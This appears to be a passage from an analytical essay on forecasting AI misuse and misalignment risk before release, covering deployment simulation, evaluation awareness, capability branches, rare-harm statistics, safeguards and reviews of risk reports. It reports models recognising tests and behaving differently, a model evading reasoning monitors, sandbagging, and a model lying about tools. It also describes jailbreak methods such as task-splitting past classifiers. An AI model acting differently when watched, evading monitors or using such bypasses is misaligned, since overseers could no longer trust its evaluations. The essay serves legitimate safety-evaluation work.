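Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected laboratory conditions. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could also detect their simulation. They gave another copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for thoughts about how people or graders might be checking it.

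| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classes the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning considers how others are checking it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The ordinary evaluations included tests of scheming, coding and mathematics. GPT-5.2 recognised them as tests mostly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It sometimes mistook real conversations for tests when users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

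The simulation has to make the model suspicious about as often as real use does, but it doesn't need to remove all suspicion. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects nothing and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 5% of conversations both in the simulation and in use, it will misbehave in about 0.96% of conversations in each, and the forecast will be right. If an ordinary evaluation makes it suspicious every time, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of those conversations, and the developer will underestimate the problem almost tenfold.

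The simulation did not match real use perfectly. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test less often in the simulation, although the numbers are tiny. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors or unexpected file changes can make a model suspicious. These happen in real use, and a simulation may leave some of them out.

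GPT-5.2 is also about a year old, and newer models seem more alert to testing. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results come from tests, so they don't show how often either model suspects a test in ordinary use, but they make it riskier to assume that good behaviour in an ordinary evaluation will continue after release.

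Evaluation branches are especially prone to this problem because developers usually test them with lists of exam-style questions, the format that GPT-5.2 recognised almost every time. The capability tests in the table were nearly as easy to recognise as the alignment tests, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. A branch may therefore have recognised a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. But the experiments with password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning on the dangerous task may stop a branch from holding back, even if it recognises the test.

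### What the results mean for branches

Deployment simulation mostly avoids the first link, because it tests the model the company plans to release rather than a separate copy. One forecast was still wrong by a factor of 21, largely because the test environment differed from the real one. A branch also has different weights, and developers usually test it in a special environment, so its scores could be misleading for both reasons.

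Another difference is that the simulation estimates propensity in ordinary conversations, while a branch's score measures capability. Very few people ask ChatGPT for help with a pathogen, and those who do may not be skilled at getting round refusals. A model could therefore have a tiny rate of dangerous answers in ordinary use and still give a determined attacker a great deal of help. Even a perfect forecast of everyday behaviour would be weak evidence about P, the best score anyone could get from the production model. The simulation also can't measure very rare events, because they may not appear in the sample.

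The outcome in these studies is also a grader's count of misbehaviour, which is not the same as harm. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but if the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times and the forecast will look accurate. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intent, so they would work less well on a model that reasons less openly. Having people check a sample of replies would reveal some of these errors.

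### Forecasting from a branch and checking the result

The part of OpenAI's method that would transfer best to branches is writing down a forecast and then checking it. A developer could test the candidate model to estimate how often it will answer dangerous requests, and test the branch to estimate how good the answers will be.

Suppose the developer collects 10,000 real conversation openings in which someone asks for virology help that the model ought to refuse. The candidate answers 2% of them. The branch answers nearly all of them, and graders judge 70% of its answers correct. The forecast is then

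0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4% of requests receive a correct dangerous answer

After the release, the developer takes 10,000 new requests of the same kind and measures both parts again. Suppose the production model answers 3% of them, but only 40% of those answers are correct. The actual rate of correct answers is then 1.2% of all requests, which is close to the forecast even though the predictions for both parts were badly wrong. The model refused less often than expected, but it answered mainly the easy requests. The developer should therefore record and check the two parts separately. The developer should also compare the forecast with the previous model's rate. If that was 1.3%, assuming no change would have given a more accurate forecast than using the branch.

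From this design, the developer would learn about ordinary users. To check a claim about an upper bound, the developer would need skilled testers to attack the released model for a fixed number of hours, using ordinary customer accounts and without knowing the forecast. The test questions should stay secret, since Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests only because it knew them in detail.

The developer could then trace the errors as Williams and colleagues did, by changing one thing at a time.

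| What the developer tests | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The original branch, made from an early snapshot | 70% | |
| A new branch, made from the final model with the same recipe | 76% | +6, from the later training |
| The same new branch, run on the software that serves customers | 73% | −3, from the test environment |
| The released model, attacked by skilled testers | 58% | −15, from refusals and other safeguards |

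In this invented example, the later training added six points of ability that the original branch lacked. The upper bound still seems to hold, but only because the safeguards kept the testers' result 12 points below the branch's. If someone found a better jailbreak, the released model might reach 73%, and the bound would fail.

The developer should also decide in advance how large an error it will accept, as in the European road test. If OpenAI had accepted actual rates of up to 2.1 times the forecast, five of its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have failed. A branch whose forecasts often failed could still help find problems, but the developer couldn't use a low score from it to justify weaker safeguards.

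These checks should include a random sample of the models cleared on the basis of the forecasts, like the audits Schultzberg recommends. They happen after release, when a developer that has published the weights can no longer tighten the safeguards. That developer also won't see most of the conversations, so it could repeat the attack by skilled testers but not the comparison with ordinary use.

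## Relying on a branch when the harm is too rare to count

OpenAI could check its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools because the model did so about 200 times in every 100,000 replies. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophic misuse this way. As far as the public record shows, no one has killed people with a biological weapon that a language model helped them make, so developers have no outcomes to compare with their branches' scores.

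### How little a run of zeros proves

Suppose each of n opportunities carries the same independent chance p of a catastrophe, and no catastrophe happens. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the highest plausible value of p is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 opportunities without a catastrophe, the chance per opportunity could still be as high as one in 1,000.

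Handling many conversations doesn't give an AI company a tighter limit on catastrophes per year. If a billion conversations in a year lead to no catastrophe, the rate is probably below three per billion. But if the company expects another billion next year, that limit still allows three catastrophes. Counting days instead gives a limit of 3/365 a day, which is again three a year, because the company has still observed only one year. It would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below one per century.

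Even then, the calculation assumes that p stays the same. Developers release stronger models every few months, so most of the incident-free years so far are evidence about models that attackers would no longer choose.

### Estimating the risk in parts

Engineers usually assess the risk of a rare accident by estimating its likelihood and severity separately, then multiplying them. AI safety benchmarks seldom support this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled justification for the levels.

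For deliberate misuse, a developer can split the risk into four factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of getting past safeguards × added chance of success × size of harm

The added chance of success is how much more likely an attempt is to succeed with the model's help than without it. A branch's score is mainly evidence about this factor.

Suppose a developer offers one model in two versions, a public one with strong classifiers and one without classifiers that only vetted organisations can use. The branch scores 70% in both cases because it is made from the model they share. The developer estimates that the model adds 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and that a successful cyberattack costs $20 million.

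| Deployment | Attempts a year | Chance of getting past safeguards | Extra successful attacks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, classifiers working | 2,000 | 1% | 1 | $20 million |
| Public, after a jailbreak spreads | 2,000 | 30% | 30 | $600 million |
| Vetted organisations, no classifiers | 10 | 100% | 0.5 | $10 million |

The version without classifiers carries the least risk here, because so few of its users would attempt an attack. The jailbreak multiplies the harm from the public version by 30 without changing the branch's score.

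Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who get past safeguards are not typical. Suppose 990 of 1,000 attackers are novices, who have a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards. If they do, the model raises their chance of success by 1 percentage point. The other ten are experts, who have a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards and gain 10 points. The model then adds about 0.55 successes a year, nearly all by experts. Multiplying the 1,000 attackers by their average chance of getting past the safeguards and their average gain yields only 0.11, a fivefold underestimate. The developer should therefore estimate each type of attacker separately.

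That requires a list of attackers and what they might try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

### One model under two access regimes

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Evaluating a branch made from the shared weights would produce the same score for both.

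Anthropic began this arrangement in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and had given only a handful of organisations access. The new model was more capable than anything Anthropic had previously released, so it was the safeguards that had improved. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some high-risk topics. The company expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.

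Safeguards can have a large effect on measured capability. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's own defences. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but its classifiers fired throughout the cyber capability tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does, and publishes no separate cyber capability scores for it. This conclusion is right only while the classifiers work, because anyone who got past them would be using the same model that built exploits in 98% of attempts.

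Outside testers at Trajectory Labs tried to do that for Fable 5.1. They spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. If every request were an independent attack, the success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But one attack can take many requests, and if the 6,500 requests amounted to 65 attacks, the success rate would probably be below about 5%.

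The count of zero also depends on what the testers treat as a success. In four sessions they obtained an exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, the testers got something past the safeguards, but Fable added little to their chance of success.

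Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask Fable 5.1 for information. The attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use queries, which have both harmless and harmful purposes. The success rate on similar harmful queries could still be as high as 3%, because only 100 were tested.

However, real attackers won't choose their methods at random. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models in over 99% of cases. Suppose classifiers block 20 techniques 99% of the time and a twenty-first only half the time. A technique chosen at random would succeed about 3% of the time, but an attacker who knows which one to use would succeed 50% of the time.

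Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Researchers still have to convert a score into an added chance of success, and without outcome data, they have asked experts to do it. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked them to estimate probabilities for a misuse scenario.

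Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) went further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each broken into steps. Human experts and language models acting as experts then estimated how AI with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers combined these estimates by simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from each estimate's range. They acknowledge that the results are very uncertain, and hope that publishing the separate estimates will let experts see exactly where they disagree.

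Wide ranges are hard to avoid when several uncertain numbers have to be multiplied. Suppose experts know each of the four factors in the formula only to within a factor of three either way. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of

3^√4 = 9

If the estimate is $20 million, the true figure could then be anywhere from about $2 million to $180 million. If the same pessimism or optimism affects all four judgements, the factor rises to 3^4 = 81.

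A comparison between two models can be more reliable than the estimate for either model alone. If both models have the same users, safeguards and possible harms, those three factors cancel, and the comparison depends only on the experts' judgement of how the two scores differ. This advantage disappears if the developer changes the safeguards along with the model.

Some of the factors can come from data instead. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with how often the relevant requests occur in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk. They also estimated one medium-sized platform's liability at roughly $10,000 a year. That estimate used typical severities, so it isn't informative about catastrophes, where nearly all the expected harm may come from a few extreme cases.

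### Counting cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, so they are the best available field for checking such estimates. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks using AI tools. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

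Japan has published firmer numbers. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day).

These figures show that something changed, but not how much any one model contributed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, just as the rise began in Britain, yet the British agency described attackers using cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. Victims may also have become better at noticing intrusions or quicker to report them, so a rise in reported breaches doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks. Many of the Japanese breaches may have had nothing to do with AI.

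A comparison group would help. Suppose attacks that AI makes easier rise from 100 a month to 400, while attacks that AI hardly affects rise from 100 to 200. If better reporting and other general trends affected both kinds equally, those trends would explain one doubling and AI would explain the other. That would still be the effect of all models together. To isolate one model's effect, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used and estimate what the attacker could have done with the next best one.

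Even if scores matched harm well in cybersecurity, that wouldn't show that they do in biology. A hacker can try thousands of targets with little effort, while someone growing a pathogen has to succeed at slow physical work, and novices in the Active Site trial rarely did, with or without a model.

### How institutions decide before the evidence is complete

The FDA classes surrogate endpoints as validated, reasonably likely to predict benefit, or still under evaluation. Those in the second group can support accelerated approval. A December 2022 law lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which should prevent some of the delays that kept drugs such as Makena on sale for years.

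A branch's score would reach the middle level at best. The argument for relying on the score is often plausible, but an uplift trial or an attack by skilled testers can confirm only part of that argument.

Medicine also relies on reports from doctors and patients after a drug or vaccine is approved. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US reporting system for vaccines helped uncover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Such a system can detect side effects too rare to show up in a trial because reports of individual cases accumulate. AI developers can't wait for catastrophes to accumulate, so they would have to collect reports of near misses, such as foiled attacks in which a model had given real help.

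The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about branches. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and mentions fine-tuning as one method, so that they are less likely to underestimate a model or be misled by sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could manage, which is close to the standard OpenAI set itself for gpt-oss.

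The code normally requires independent outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the developer already has reason to consider acceptably safe. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences likely to increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

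This shortcut makes sense for small updates, but a short benchmark is poor evidence that two models are equally dangerous. If both models score 98% on a test that has become too easy, they will look equally safe even if the newer one is much more capable.

A drug company has to provide positive evidence before it can sell a drug, whereas AI companies' own frameworks typically call for added protections when the company can't rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections in 2025 after tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year, though most of the commitments were voluntary.

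Anthropic's framework for cyberattacks has two tiers. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with known methods but depends on people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and invent new attacks. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but added protections to Fable 5.1 because the model was getting closer to Tier 2. That is a sensible use of a safety margin, although neither tier corresponds to a published score.

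Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the second biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimates suggest a big improvement, though the low feasibility scores suggest that a serious limitation remains. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the threshold, but wants to know what result would have changed the company's mind.

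Anthropic's August report also lists changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research since the previous report. Such changes can be justified, since a threshold written for older models may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But outsiders can't easily tell a better threshold from a more convenient one unless the developer reports how the model would have done against the old threshold.

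### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers can test whether a developer's argument supports its conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low as of July 2026.

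Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

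The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. A more thorough review might have found stronger evidence for the safeguards, or further problems. But if the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve. Developers would have to show at each release either that the models still can't do enough damage or that the safeguards are now good enough to keep the risk low without that limit.

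METR has reached a similar point on automated AI research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much better access to private data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

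Anthropic argued that it had stayed below that threshold partly because its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of research due to AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up this research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Although 1.9 is below 2, the upper figure means that a doubling can't be ruled out.

### Using a branch only to rule danger out

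One way to cope with all this uncertainty is to ask less of the branch. A developer could use a low score to conclude that a model isn't dangerous, and draw no conclusion from a high one. Let T be the score below which a model could not give serious help, and m a safety margin. The rule is then

danger ruled out only if B + m < T

This argument holds even if every attacker gets full use of the model, so the developer doesn't need to make the most speculative estimates: how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will get past the classifiers.

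The margin has to cover everything the branch might have missed. If T is 80%, the developer might allow 6 points for later training, 5 for variation between branches and 10 for tools that other people will build after the release. A branch would then have to score below 59%. A branch that scored 50% would pass, but if scores rise by 10 points with each new model, the next model's branch would score 60% and fail.

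One objection is that a rule like this soon stops clearing anything, and for the leading models that has already happened in several areas. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it can no longer use low scores to argue that the model lacks this ability. Recent Claude models have also beaten the best human results on many automated tests of AI research. Anthropic no longer gives these tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. A developer that could use branches only to rule danger out could conclude nothing from them about its most important products.

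Harder tests can postpone the problem. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model must find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, using records from the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, so a clearly lower score is evidence that a model could not. The 85% figure is a useful public statement of T, but it rests on Anthropic's judgement. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations. If so, better elicitation could have raised its score.

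The objection is correct about the strongest models, but it doesn't justify concluding more from a high score than the evidence supports. When a branch fails the rule, the developer can assume that the model would give serious help and check whether the safeguards would still keep the risk acceptable. The score is only needed to prompt that check. False alarms do harm because strict classifiers block legitimate research, but the developer can use uplift trials to find out whether it has been too cautious.

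The rule also remains useful for smaller models, and for dangers that even the best models are still far from posing. It matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't rely on safeguards once it has published the weights. Without a low score and an adequate margin, the developer would have to argue that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, or decide not to publish.
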